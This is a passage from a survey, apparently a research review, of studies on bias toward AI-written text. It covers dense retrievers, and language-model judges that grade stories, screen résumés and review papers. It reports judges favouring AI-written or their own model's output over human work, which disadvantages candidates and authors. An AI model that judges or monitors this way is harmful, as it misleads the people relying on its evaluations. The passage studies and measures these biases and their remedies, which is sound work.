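The dense retrievers in the first study had all learned from MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with passages that people marked as relevant. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, asked whether the preference was there before that training. They started from four unsupervised retrievers, which learn without human relevance labels, for example by treating two extracts from one document as a match. They then compared versions tuned on different data. The table shows the relative difference for first place on NQ320K, where negative values favour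 AI text:

| Retriever | No relevance labels | MS MARCO | Human-written NQ320K | AI-rewritten NQ320K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | +51% | −17% | +44% | −6% |
| Contriever | +18% | −23% | +96% | −50% |
| AugTriever TQGen+ | −96% | +7% | +46% | +16% |
| AugTriever All | −91% | −5% | +33% | −4% |

Before tuning with relevance labels, the four retrievers did not consistently rank either AI or human text higher. After tuning on MS MARCO, three of them ranked AI text higher on NQ320K, and all four did on SciFact. After tuning on the human-written NQ320K passages, all four ranked human text higher, though E5 and Contriever had already done so before tuning. Tuning on human-written SciFact abstracts gave mixed results.

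Xion and Nejdl describe the shift towards AI text after tuning on MS MARCO as consistent, but in three of their eight comparisons, the retriever favoured AI text more strongly before tuning than after. Some of the tuned models also became poor at retrieval. On SciFact, AugTriever TQGen+ put a relevant abstract first for 46% of the 300 queries before tuning and for only 10% afterwards. Its 76% preference for AI text after tuning is therefore based on about 20 queries where it ranked an AI text first and 9 where it ranked a human text first.

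They also tested the perplexity explanation on individual pairs. They attached BERT's word-predicting layer to each retriever, so that perplexity would be based on the retriever's own representation of the text, and counted how often the version with lower perplexity also got the higher relevance score. The rate was close to or below the 50% expected by chance for all the models and datasets. For the MS MARCO version of Contriever on SciFact it was 46%, even though that retriever tended to score AI text higher. This counts against the perplexity explanation, but the added layer may fit a tuned retriever badly, and the resulting noise in the perplexity measure would pull the rate towards 50%.

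### Thirteen retrievers on fourteen datasets

In a broader test, Huang and colleagues ran 13 retrievers on 14 datasets of human passages and Llama 2 rewrites. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels ranked AI passages higher on every dataset (ΔNDSR@5 was negative in all 70 combinations), though the difference was not always significant. Their average ΔNDSR@5 ranged from −0.10 to −0.12, so AI passages held about 55% of the weight in the top five. The five general-purpose embedding models and three unsupervised retrievers gave mixed results.

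The researchers then tuned the three unsupervised retrievers on MS MARCO in the same way:

| Retriever | Average ΔNDSR@5 before | After | Datasets favouring AI before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +0.02 | −0.07 | 7 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| E5 | −0.02 | −0.11 | 8 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| SimCSE | +0.17 | −0.09 | 1 of 14 | 13 of 14 |

Comparing each retriever before and after relevance training gives the best evidence that this training can create a preference for AI text. SimCSE changed most, from favouring human text almost everywhere to favouring AI text almost everywhere.

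Length accounts for part of the effect. Most of the AI rewrites were shorter than the originals, and dense retrievers can favour short passages. When the researchers used a different model to write longer versions, the average for TAS-B, one of the five retrievers trained on relevance labels, shrank from −0.12 to −0.04. The preference for AI text remained on most datasets even though the AI versions were now longer than the originals. It also appeared in all 25 combinations tested with rewrites by Qwen3-32B, a newer model than Llama 2.

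### What each explanation can account for

If a preference for predictable text came from the underlying language model, retrievers built on BERT should show it before they are trained on any relevance labels. But SimCSE, which is built on BERT, mostly favoured human text. Perplexity alone also can't explain why tuning changes a retriever's preference, since the passages stay the same and so does their perplexity under any fixed model. The temperature experiment doesn't settle the question, because its retrievers had already been trained on MS MARCO.

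Retrievers may still learn to favor low perplexity from the labels. In MS MARCO, passages labeled relevant have perplexity about 0.21 standard deviations lower than the rest, and AI rewrites have perplexity about 0.27 standard deviations lower than their originals. The relevant passages and the rewrites also use slightly rarer words. A retriever that learns to score human text higher for these features will also score AI text somewhat higher. But across 57.6 million pairs of queries and passages, the correlation between perplexity and score was between −0.02 and −0.03, so perplexity accounts for about a thousandth of the variation in scores. An effect this small can still decide the order of two nearly identical passages, but other features could also contribute.

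A correction that doesn't rely on perplexity points the same way. Huang and colleagues averaged the difference between the embeddings of AI and human versions, scaled it to length 1 to get a direction n, and removed that component from each passage's embedding v:

v′ = v − (v · n)n

Across 25 combinations of retriever and dataset, this left 51% of the original preference, while the perplexity correction left 65%. Relevance training explains more of the evidence than perplexity does, but it can't explain why some unsupervised retrievers favour AI text on particular datasets. Huang and colleagues call it a plausible contributor rather than the only cause.

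### An error learned from human labels

The training method shows how correct labels can produce this error. In theory, the best score a retriever can learn, apart from a constant for each query, is

score = log [ probability of the passage among positives / probability among negatives ]

Suppose that, among passages on the same subject, 60% of positives and 40% of negatives have a smooth, textbook style. That style then adds log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, to a passage's score, while a rougher style subtracts 0.41. An AI rewrite in the smooth style would score 0.81 higher than a rougher original with the same meaning. This can happen even if the people who labelled the passages didn't prefer smooth writing, if passages that answer questions well tend to come from edited pages and the negatives come from all kinds of pages.

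To test this, Huang and colleagues trained BERT retrievers with the same positives but different negatives. When each query's negatives were passages marked relevant to other queries, the positives and negatives came from the same pool, and the average ΔNDSR@5 was only −0.02. Adding negatives from the whole collection made it −0.10, and using only those made it −0.11. Negatives from the whole collection are also harder to tell from the right answer, because the researchers choose ones that resemble it. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of source, they used BM25 to pick similarly hard negatives from the passages marked relevant to other queries. The average was again −0.02, so the negatives' source mattered more than their difficulty.

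The choice of negatives may also explain a conflict between the two studies. Huang and colleagues tested a public retriever trained only on Natural Questions, the source of NQ320K, and it ranked AI text higher on all 14 datasets, with an average of −0.26. Xion and Nejdl's retrievers ranked human text higher after tuning on NQ320K, apparently with other queries' positives as negatives. Their retrievers may instead have learned the human versions during training, since the training and test passages apparently came from the same collection. Both explanations are guesses until someone trains both kinds of retriever on the same data.

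False-news classifiers learned to associate AI style with falsehood when false stories by ChatGPT were added to their training data. Retrievers, however, can learn to favour AI text without seeing any, because human labels alone can determine the direction of the error. Checking that every training passage was human-written and every label correct would therefore not reveal the fault. Choosing negatives from the same pool as the positives reduces the bias, but in Huang and colleagues' experiment it also slightly lowered average nDCG@5, a measure of ranking quality, from 0.493 to 0.475.

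## Language-model judges comparing human and AI work

A language-model judge gets its standard from a prompt, whereas a search system learns what counts as relevant during training. The same model can grade a short story or screen a job applicant, so people use judges for tasks that no other monitor covers, including some where experts disagree about quality.

### Scores, pairs and order

Some prompts ask the judge for a score. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) gave a judge a short story, the definition of one quality such as surprise, and a scale from 1 (no evidence of the quality) to 5 (clear, strong evidence). The judge returned a whole number with a brief justification and an excerpt. They had first asked for scores on 11 qualities at once, but the scores rose and fell together, which made it hard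 to tell a polished but derivative story from a rough but inventive one. They then switched to a separate request for each quality.

Other prompts show the judge two texts and ask for the better one. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, told a model it was a résumé screener, showed it two texts labelled A and B, and asked for a single letter. This method can make a small difference look large, because a judge that rates AI text very slightly higher every time will choose it in 100% of pairs. Scores show the size of a difference, but many judges give nearly everything a high score, which leaves little room for differences to appear.

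The order of the texts also affects judges' choices. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between human and AI descriptions. Llama 3.1 70B chose the first of two product descriptions 73% of the time, while Qwen2.5 72B chose the first of two paper abstracts 40% of the time. If the AI text always came first, Llama would seem to favour AI even if it had no preference for it. Researchers therefore show each pair in both orders, or randomise the order across many pairs.

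Swapping the order removes a false preference, but it can also hide part of a real one. Suppose a judge automatically picks the first text in 80% of comparisons, and picks the AI text nine times out of ten in the rest. With the order balanced, the automatic choices split evenly between human and AI, so the judge's overall rate of choosing AI is

0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.58

A judge's measured preference for AI text can be only 58% even if it chooses the AI text 90% of the time when the order of the two texts doesn't decide its answer. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found that order decided a median of 40% of the items in the runs by Laurito and colleagues that recorded it.

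### Short stories

Tutone and colleagues compared 100 stories that people had posted on Reddit in response to writing prompts with 100 stories by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model wrote 20 stories, and together they covered 100 other prompts from the same forum. Llama 3.3 70B judged the stories, and 115 people also rated them, giving 441 sets of ratings. Neither the judge nor the people knew who had written each story.

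People saw little difference between the two groups. Their average ratings favoured the AI stories significantly on only two of the 11 qualities, authenticity and elaboration. The judge scored the AI stories significantly higher on all 11. For originality, people gave the human stories an average of 3.13 and the AI stories 3.18, while the judge gave the human stories 4.68 and every AI story 5.00. The overscoring is the judge's gap minus the people's gap:

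(5.00 − 4.68) − (3.18 − 3.13) = 0.27

The same calculation for some of the other qualities gives a less uniform picture. The gaps in the table are the AI average minus the human average:

| Quality | People's gap | Judge's gap | Overscoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +0.15 | +0.70 | 0.55 |
| Fluency | +0.19 | +0.57 | 0.38 |
| Originality | +0.05 | +0.32 | 0.27 |
| Surprise | −0.13 | +0.13 | 0.26 |
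| Creativity overall | +0.11 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| Elaboration | +0.37 | +0.14 | −0.23 |

People found the human stories more surprising and the judge found the AI stories more surprising, but the people's gap of 0.13 is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The originality result is also less secure than the row of perfect scores suggests, because 0.27 is slightly less than two standard errors from zero. The overscoring on novelty is more than three standard errors from zero.

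By this measure, the judge did not overscore the AI stories on overall creativity or elaboration. But it gave the human stories 4.90 and 4.86 out of 5 on these qualities, so no AI story could score much higher. The 5-point limit may also be hiding some overscoring on other qualities.

Llama gave every AI story the same score on six of the 11 qualities, including creativity, so those scores are useless for choosing among the AI stories. For the human stories, its scores correlated weakly with people's ratings, with a Kendall correlation of 0.31 for elaboration and 0.23 for creativity, but only 0.01 for surprise.

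The human and AI writers answered different prompts, so the stories were not matched pairs, and each story had only about two human ratings. The website offered every story in English and Italian, and Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian. Because 105 of the 115 participants were native Italian speakers, many may have read the human stories in an AI model's words, which would obscure any difference between the two sources.

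*The human-authorship halo* (2025), another study of literary writing, found no preference for AI text. When AI judges chose between a human and an AI passage without being told which was which, they picked the AI passage 49.5% of the time. The figure fell to 41.0% when correct labels described the AI author as award-winning, and rose to 60.6% when the labels were swapped. The judges tended to choose whichever passage was labeled human. Language-model judges therefore do not always prefer AI writing, and labels can shift their choices toward the human passage.

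### Two descriptions of the same thing

Laurito and colleagues compared human and AI descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote the AI descriptions and also acted as judges. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced each human listing to a plain list of features, from which the models wrote new descriptions. For the papers, the models wrote abstracts from the full text, with instructions to stay close to the original abstract's length.

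The judges had to choose between products, papers or films, not between their descriptions. In an earlier version of the study, *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), the prompt required the judge to pick one product for a client who wanted a decision, even if the two were practically identical. Both descriptions were of the same product, so a consistent preference could only come from how the product was described.

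Thirteen research assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written what, about six of them for each type of item. They judged only descriptions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4:

| Items | AI writer | People choosing AI | Models choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
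| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

For product descriptions, people mostly chose the human-written text and models mostly chose the AI-written text. Żatuchin calculates that models chose the AI text 26 to 59 percentage points more often than people did, depending on the judge and the writer. For GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, people and models both preferred the AI version, but models did so more often. For GPT-3.5's film summaries, models did not choose the AI version more often than people did.

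The film summaries are also the least fair comparison. The models wrote theirs from only the title and year, so the human and AI versions could differ in what they said about the plot as well as in style.

The human baseline is weak. Half a dozen assistants can't represent shoppers, and unlike the models, they were allowed to answer that they had no preference. If the researchers counted those answers in the total, the human percentages would be somewhat too low. Closing the 53-point gap on GPT-4's product descriptions would take a much larger error, but the gaps of 11 to 17 points for papers and films are less reliable.

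Laurito and colleagues argue that any real sign of quality in the wording should affect human readers too, so the rate at which people prefer the AI text is a plausible upper limit on how much of the models' preference is justified. They make this argument in reply to the objection that models might notice useful details that people miss. It is most convincing for the products, because the AI descriptions were based on facts taken from the human ones.

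### Résumés

Xu and colleagues used 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before AI writing tools were common. They removed the short summary at the top of each résumé and had a model write a new 30-to-80-word summary from the rest. The same model then compared its summary with the human one and chose the stronger candidate. They tested nine models, from GPT-4o down to a version of Llama with a billion parameters.

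The study reports bias as the share of pairs in which the model chose its own version minus the share in which it chose the human version. A bias of 82% means the model chose its own version 91% of the time and the human version 9% of the time. Before any correction for quality, eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries, with biases of 26% to 98%.

Some of this preference could be deserved, because the AI summaries might simply be better written. The researchers used a regression to separate the two. For two summaries of the same résumé, it predicts the odds that the judge prefers each one:

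log odds = β₁ × (written by the judge) + effects of measured quality

The quality measures included length, vocabulary, tone, grammar and how closely the summary matched the rest of the résumé. The coefficient β₁ measures the preference that remains after controlling for them. For GPT-4o, it corresponds to odds of about ten to one in favour of the model's own text. The five large models had corrected biases of 67% to 82%. Mistral 7B had a bias of 28%, the three-billion-parameter Llama model had 12%, and the smallest Llama had no significant bias towards its own text.

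As a second check, 18 people compared résumé summaries without knowing their source. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own versions, even when people had judged the human-written version better. But people and models answered slightly different questions. People could open the full résumé and were asked which summary represented it better, while the models saw only the two summaries and were asked which candidate was stronger.

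That difference matters because the AI summaries often contained more facts. In one example, the human summary mentions a friendly attitude and an ability to solve network problems. GPT-4o's version adds a degree, a second language and high customer satisfaction, all taken from further down the résumé. A judge that saw only the summaries had some reason to rate the candidate in GPT-4o's version as stronger, and the quality measures may not have fully accounted for the extra facts.

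In another test, which largely avoids the problem, Xu and colleagues had the models reword the human summary without changing the candidate's experience or qualifications. The bias became smaller, but most models still favoured their own wording, and the bias of some still exceeded 90%. This test is better evidence than the main experiment that style affects the choice.

To estimate the effect on hiring, the researchers simulated shortlists for 24 occupations. In each run, they pooled the human and AI versions of five candidates' résumés, and a judge chose four finalists from the ten. An unbiased judge would choose two AI versions on average, but candidates with a summary by the judge's own model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

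The simulation isolates the effect of the summary because the two groups have identical qualifications. In a real pool, some candidates are much better qualified than others, so the summary would decide fewer cases. The 23% to 60% advantage is best read as applying to equally qualified candidates.

### Reducing the bias in résumé screening

Xu and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was an instruction not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the résumé, and to focus on the quality of the content. The second was a majority vote between the original judge and the two smallest Llama models. The table shows the bias after the correction for quality:

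| Judge | Original prompt | Told to ignore authorship | Vote with two small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The instruction helped Llama a lot but DeepSeek very little, so an employer couldn't rely on it without testing the particular model. Even a judge with a bias of 30% chooses its own version 65% of the time.

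Part of the improvement from voting would appear even if both small models answered at random. They would overrule the large model only when both disagreed with it, which would happen a quarter of the time. The vote would follow the large model in the other three quarters, so any bias would shrink by half (3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2), and GPT-4o's would fall from 82% to 41%. Random votes would also halve the large model's ability to pick the better résumé. A lower bias therefore doesn't show that the panel judges better, and an employer would need to check the panel's choices against pairs where people had agreed on the stronger résumé.

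Each judge in these tests compared a human summary with one its own model had written, so the results can't show whether the judge would have rated another model's summary as highly.

### A simulated conference

Peer review involves longer texts and harder judgements. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, simulated a machine learning conference with 100 real human submissions and AI papers on the same topics. DeepSeek models produced the ideas for the AI papers and wrote them. Running experiments would have taken too long, so the models predicted the results and reported those predictions.

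An AI review system then reviewed every paper. Three simulated reviewers gave scores from 1 to 10, simulated authors replied, the reviewers scored the paper again, and a simulated chair gave a final score. The system accepted a paper if the average of these seven scores was at least 6. When Li and colleagues tested it on 100 other human papers, it matched the conference's real decisions about 74% of the time, and its scores correlated with the human reviewers' scores at 0.50.

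The system accepted 78% of the AI papers and 49% of the human ones. The average scores were closer, at 6.21 and 5.94. Many papers scored near the acceptance threshold, so a difference of less than 0.3 points could change many decisions. The AI papers also averaged higher when other models, including GPT-4o, reviewed the papers.

To check the scores, the researchers took the 15 pairs in which the AI paper outscored the human paper by the most and asked two people per pair to choose the better paper. The judges chose the human paper in 17 of the 30 judgements (56.7%) and the AI paper in 10 (33.3%), and called the other three ties. That margin could be chance, and pairs with such large score differences are not typical. Three of the 13 judges had also co-written the study, and six had never reviewed a paper.

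A simpler reason to think the AI papers were overscored is that their results were invented, and a paper with invented results should not be published, however well it reads. Reviewers who saw only the text could not have known the results were invented, so the high acceptance rate partly reflects the limits of reviewing from a manuscript.

A test on the human papers gives clearer evidence about style. An AI model reworded them paragraph by paragraph, with instructions to preserve the content. After it had reworded 40% of the text, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, apparently because of the wording alone. That increase was almost as large as the gap between human and AI papers. The reworded papers also became more like the AI papers in features such as vocabulary.

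The AI reviewers also marked down human-written papers about risks, bias and other problems. Authors could have an AI model revise rejected papers to address the reviews, then resubmit them. All the AI papers had been accepted by the third round, but 5% of the human papers were still rejected after the sixth. Real reviewers had given those papers middling scores, and a real conference had accepted one of them.

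### Real papers and real reviews

In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) looked for the same effect in more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three machine learning conferences, ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They used a statistical method based on word frequencies to estimate how much of each text came from a language model, and counted papers and reviews above 15% as LLM-assisted.

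The main analysis used ICLR in 2024 and 2025, because that conference also publishes its rejected papers. These are the average ratings:

| | Other reviews | LLM-assisted reviews | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other papers | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| LLM-assisted papers | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

LLM-assisted reviews were kinder to both kinds of paper, but they seemed especially kind to LLM-assisted papers. The researchers measured the extra kindness with a regression:

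rating = β₀ + β₁P + β₂R + β₃PR + effects of research area

P is 1 for an LLM-assisted paper and 0 otherwise, and R is defined the same way for the review. The product PR is 1 only when both are LLM-assisted, so its coefficient, β₃, is the extra benefit an LLM-assisted paper gets from an LLM-assisted review. The estimate was 0.376 points (95% confidence interval 0.221 to 0.532).

The regression compares different papers, which may differ in quality, so its result may not reflect a preference for AI writing. Most ICLR papers have several reviews, so Sharma and colleagues also compared LLM-assisted and other reviews of the same paper. In 10,945 papers with both kinds, the LLM-assisted reviews gave scores 0.340 points higher for LLM-assisted papers and 0.244 points higher for the others. The difference between these two gaps was 0.096 points, which was smaller than in the regression and no longer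 statistically significant.

The researchers attribute the original result to LLM-assisted reviews being lenient towards weak papers. They used one human review of each paper as a rough measure of its quality and compared the remaining reviews. When that review's rating was 3 or lower, LLM-assisted reviews gave scores about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did, whether or not the paper was LLM-assisted. The gap disappeared for better papers. LLM-assisted papers were more common among weak papers, making up 6.2% of the weakest group and 2.2% of the strongest.

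LLM-assisted reviews can appear to favour LLM-assisted papers when they are only more generous to weak papers. In an invented example, these reviews add 0.5 points to every weak paper and nothing to strong ones. LLM-assisted papers gain 0.40 points on average if 80% of them are weak, while other papers gain 0.20 if 40% of them are weak. The average gain is 0.20 points higher for LLM-assisted papers, although equally good papers gain the same amount whether or not they are LLM-assisted.

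This seems to account for only part of the 0.376 points in the real data. In the researchers' sample, about 52% of LLM-assisted papers and 28% of the others were in the weakest group. A bonus of 0.45 points for that group would give LLM-assisted papers an apparent advantage of about 0.11 points. That is close to the 0.096 points that remained of the 0.376 once each paper was compared with itself. One rating is a crude measure of quality, though, so weak papers could account for more of the gap.

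A small preference for AI writing is still possible. In a regression on papers of middling quality, the estimated preference was about 0.5 points and statistically significant. Across all accepted papers, the estimate was 0.134 points and could be due to chance. None of the comparisons within papers was significant at any quality level, but they included as few as 29 LLM-assisted papers.

### When every paper gets a 6 or a 7

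The reviews in that analysis came from people who had used an LLM to some extent. To see what a model does alone, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review 540 papers from ICLR 2025. It gave nearly all of them a 6 or a 7, regardless of how good human reviewers thought they were. Its ratings were higher than human reviewers' by 2.25 points for LLM-assisted papers and 1.62 points for the rest.

The difference of 0.625 points counts as overscoring, but a reviewer can produce it without preferring AI text. A reviewer that gave every paper 6.5 would score two points above people on a paper they rated 4.5, and one point above them on a paper they rated 5.5. It would therefore appear to favor whichever group people rated lower, which here was the LLM-assisted papers. The difference vanished among accepted papers, which human reviewers rated similarly whether or not they were LLM-assisted. This suggests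 that the LLM reviewer was failing to separate weak papers from strong ones, rather than favoring AI text.

GPT-4o, though lenient in its reviews, was stricter than the conference when making final decisions. When the researchers gave it the existing reviews of 230 papers, it accepted only 44, compared with the conference's 107. Correcting its final decisions for the leniency of its reviews would therefore make them worse.

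### Why the two peer-review studies differ

The same loss of signal can't explain the simulated conference. If the AI papers were worse and the reviewer couldn't tell, both groups should have scored about the same. But the AI papers scored higher, so something about them must have raised their scores. The polishing test suggests that the wording was partly responsible.

The two studies also involved very different amounts of AI. In the simulation, models wrote one set of papers from start to finish, and no person took part in the reviews. At the real conferences, people did the research and much of the writing, and a paper counted as LLM-assisted if models had written more than an estimated 15% of its text. Even GPT-4o, reviewing alone, had little AI style to respond to in such papers. Scores in the simulation rose as the AI model polished more of the text, so lightly edited papers should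 show a weaker effect. A person using an LLM to review can also reject the score it suggests.

These explanations fit the results, but nobody has tested them directly by giving the same reviewers papers of known quality with different amounts of AI writing. The reviewing models were also older. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 300 papers from ICLR 2026. GPT-5.4 and Claude gave accepted papers a median of 6 and rejected papers a median of 4, the same as human reviewers, while Gemini's medians were 8 and 6. None of the three could distinguish papers chosen for talks from those chosen for posters, though human reviewers rated the talks 6.5 and the posters 5.33. The newer models detect some of the difference between accepted and rejected papers that GPT-4o missed, but the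 study did not compare human-written with AI-written papers, so it doesn't show whether they still reward AI style.

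## Whether judges favour their own model or AI writing in general

An employer whose AI résumé screener favours summaries written by its own model needs to know whether the screener favours other AI-written summaries as much. Switching to another company's model would remove the bias if each model favours only its own text, but not if models share a preference for AI writing.

A judge might choose its own model's text because it recognises the text, because it favours predictable text whoever wrote it, or because it fails to detect that its own answer is wrong. The recognition and predictability explanations date from 2024, and later work has weakened the case for both.

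### Recognising its own text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model to summarise news articles that already had human summaries. Each model was then given one of its own summaries and one by a person or another model, and had to pick the better one and, in a separate prompt, the one it had written. "Recognition" here only means answering the authorship question correctly more often than chance. GPT-4 answered it correctly 73.5% of the time.

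The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on the authorship question. With 500 training examples, both models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. Trained models that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly, and the relationship was roughly linear.

This is suggestive, but the study had no human ratings of the summaries, so the models may have preferred their own partly because those summaries were better. All three models also preferred their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was human-written. A shared preference for AI text would produce the same pattern.

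### Preferring predictable text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used conversations in which people had already chosen between two models' answers. They compared how often a judge agreed with people in two situations:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer, when people preferred it) − P(judge picks the rival's answer, when people preferred that)

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the rival's. The difference between those rates gives it a bias of 0.520, the highest of eight models. This probably overstates its favouritism, because people preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 pairs. When one side wins that often, many of the exceptions are likely to be close calls on which an impartial judge would also disagree with people.

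To look for a cause, Wataoka and colleagues used perplexity to measure how predictable the answers were to six open models. Four of the six chose the more predictable answer more often than people did. For most of the models, this pattern was similar whether or not one of the answers was the judge's own. If predictability explains the bias, a judge favours its own text because that text is the most predictable to it, and it should also favour other models' text when that is predictable. The researchers could not test this explanation on GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because they could not obtain its perplexity values.

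### Separating the two preferences

Because Laurito and colleagues used the same five models as writers and judges, their results form a table of writers by judges, which makes it possible to separate an own-model preference from a shared one. Here is an invented table for three models, showing how often each judge chose the AI text over the human text:

| Text written by | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
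|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 91% | 80% | 75% |
| Model B | 75% | 76% | 65% |
| Model C | 65% | 60% | 61% |

Judge A seems to favour its own text heavily, but the other judges also choose model A's text often. Judge C also has an own-model preference, even though it chooses its own text less often than any other model's. Given only that model C's text is unpopular and that judge C is the least inclined to choose AI text, the expected figure in the bottom right cell would be 55%, but the actual figure is 61%.

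Żatuchin fits this model to the real tables:

yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ[i = j] + eᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is how often judge j chose text by writer i, μ is the overall average, aᵢ is the general appeal of writer i's text, bⱼ is judge j's general leaning towards AI text, and eᵢⱼ is noise. The own-model term γ applies only when the writer and judge are the same model. In a complete table, γ equals the average of the own-model cells minus the average of the other cells. In the invented table, that is 76% − 70%, or 6 percentage points.

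These are the results for the real data:

| Items | Judging own text | Judging other models' text | Own-model term | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 0.788 | 0.775 | +0.013 | −0.026 to 0.053 |
| Papers | 0.605 | 0.615 | −0.010 | −0.046 to 0.027 |
| Films | 0.674 | 0.620 | +0.054 | −0.013 to 0.121 |
| All three | | | +0.019 | −0.008 to 0.046 |

Żatuchin also ran a permutation test, recalculating the own-model term for each of the 120 ways to pair the five judges with the five writers. If it made no difference whether the judge and the writer were the same model, the real pairing would be as arbitrary as any other. With the three sets of items combined, 17 of the 120 pairings gave a term at least as large as the real one, so a term that large would not be unusual by chance (p = 0.14).

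Judges favour AI writing in general far more than they favour their own model's. All five AI judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The judge that chose a model's writing most often was that same model in 4 of 15 cases, and chance alone would give 3.

The test would have detected an own-model preference of five percentage points 97% of the time, but it could easily have missed a preference of two or three points. A more conventional regression, which treats each choice as independent, gives a significant own-model effect. Żatuchin rejects that method because the cells vary about four times as much as it assumes. For example, when Laurito's team ran one cell of the film table three times, the results were 54%, 66% and 70%.

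The judges in this data are from 2024 or earlier. None had to choose between its own text and another model's, and in such a choice even a small preference could decide the outcome. Żatuchin also discloses that he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and that the question is relevant to its business.

He applied the same test to an older experiment, in which four models answered questions using one retrieved passage and one AI-written passage. The own-model term was 14.8 points. However, models from the same family showed a similar lift, and a passage that a model writes to answer a question contains the answer that model would give anyway. A judge can therefore seem to favour its own writing when it is favouring the answer it would have given without the passage.

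### Judges that can't tell they are wrong

A model that gets a maths problem wrong may well miss the same mistake when it judges the answers. It then picks its own wrong answer, but it might have picked the wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, devised a way to tell this kind of error from a preference for the model's own work.

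Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions, and its own answer is better on 60. It picks its own answer on 54 of those 60, and also on 16 of the 40 where the rival's is better. It has picked itself 70 times, ten more than it should have. The study splits this bias into unearned credit and unrecognised merit:

bias = (share of questions where its answer is worse × how often it picks that answer) − (share where its answer is better × how often it rejects that answer)

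In the example, this is 0.40 × 0.40 − 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10. The two parts can cancel out, so a judge could have no overall bias and still give itself a lot of unearned credit. Roytburg and colleagues therefore look only at the questions where the judge's answer was worse.

On those questions, they replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that also lost to the same rival. If the judge picks this substitute on 15 of the 40 questions, it would have made 15 of its 16 errors anyway, and only one of its votes for itself needs to be explained by a preference for its own model.

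They applied the control to data from four earlier studies, including the news summaries of Panickssery and colleagues. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Task | Chance of picking its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | Open-ended requests | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
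| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

Of the 54 combinations of judge and task, 28 still showed a significant own-model preference, far more than the two or three expected by chance. Several of the largest preferences came from the larger models, but some of these rest on little data, such as the mathematics result for Qwen2.5 72B, which comes from 20 questions.

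The paper's abstract and body describe its best-known number, 89.6%, differently. The abstract reads as if the findings that remain significant cover 89.6% of the measured preference, while the body attributes 89.6% of it to judges' general errors. The detailed results support the body. Across the 50 combinations other than news summaries, the control reduced the measured preference by an average of 89.6%. Judges had on average a 39% chance of picking their own worse answer, and about 5 percentage points of that remained after the control.

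For the news summaries, no self-preference remained. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were about 20 points less likely to pick a worse summary when it was their own than when it was another model's. This undercuts the study that started the recognition account, but the comparison may not be fair. The models substituted for GPT-4 included DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which are newer and may have written better summaries. Also, GPT-5 rather than a person decided which summaries were worse.

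A judge could also favour its own wrong answer because it agrees with the content. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar but less precise, so agreement with the content is unlikely to explain all of the remaining preference.

### An average that hides large differences

Average bias across judges can be small when some favour their own answers and others favour other models' answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers whose scores from two other AI models differed by at most 0.25 points out of 10. They counted how often each judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it chose an arbitrarily designated answer in pairs by other models.

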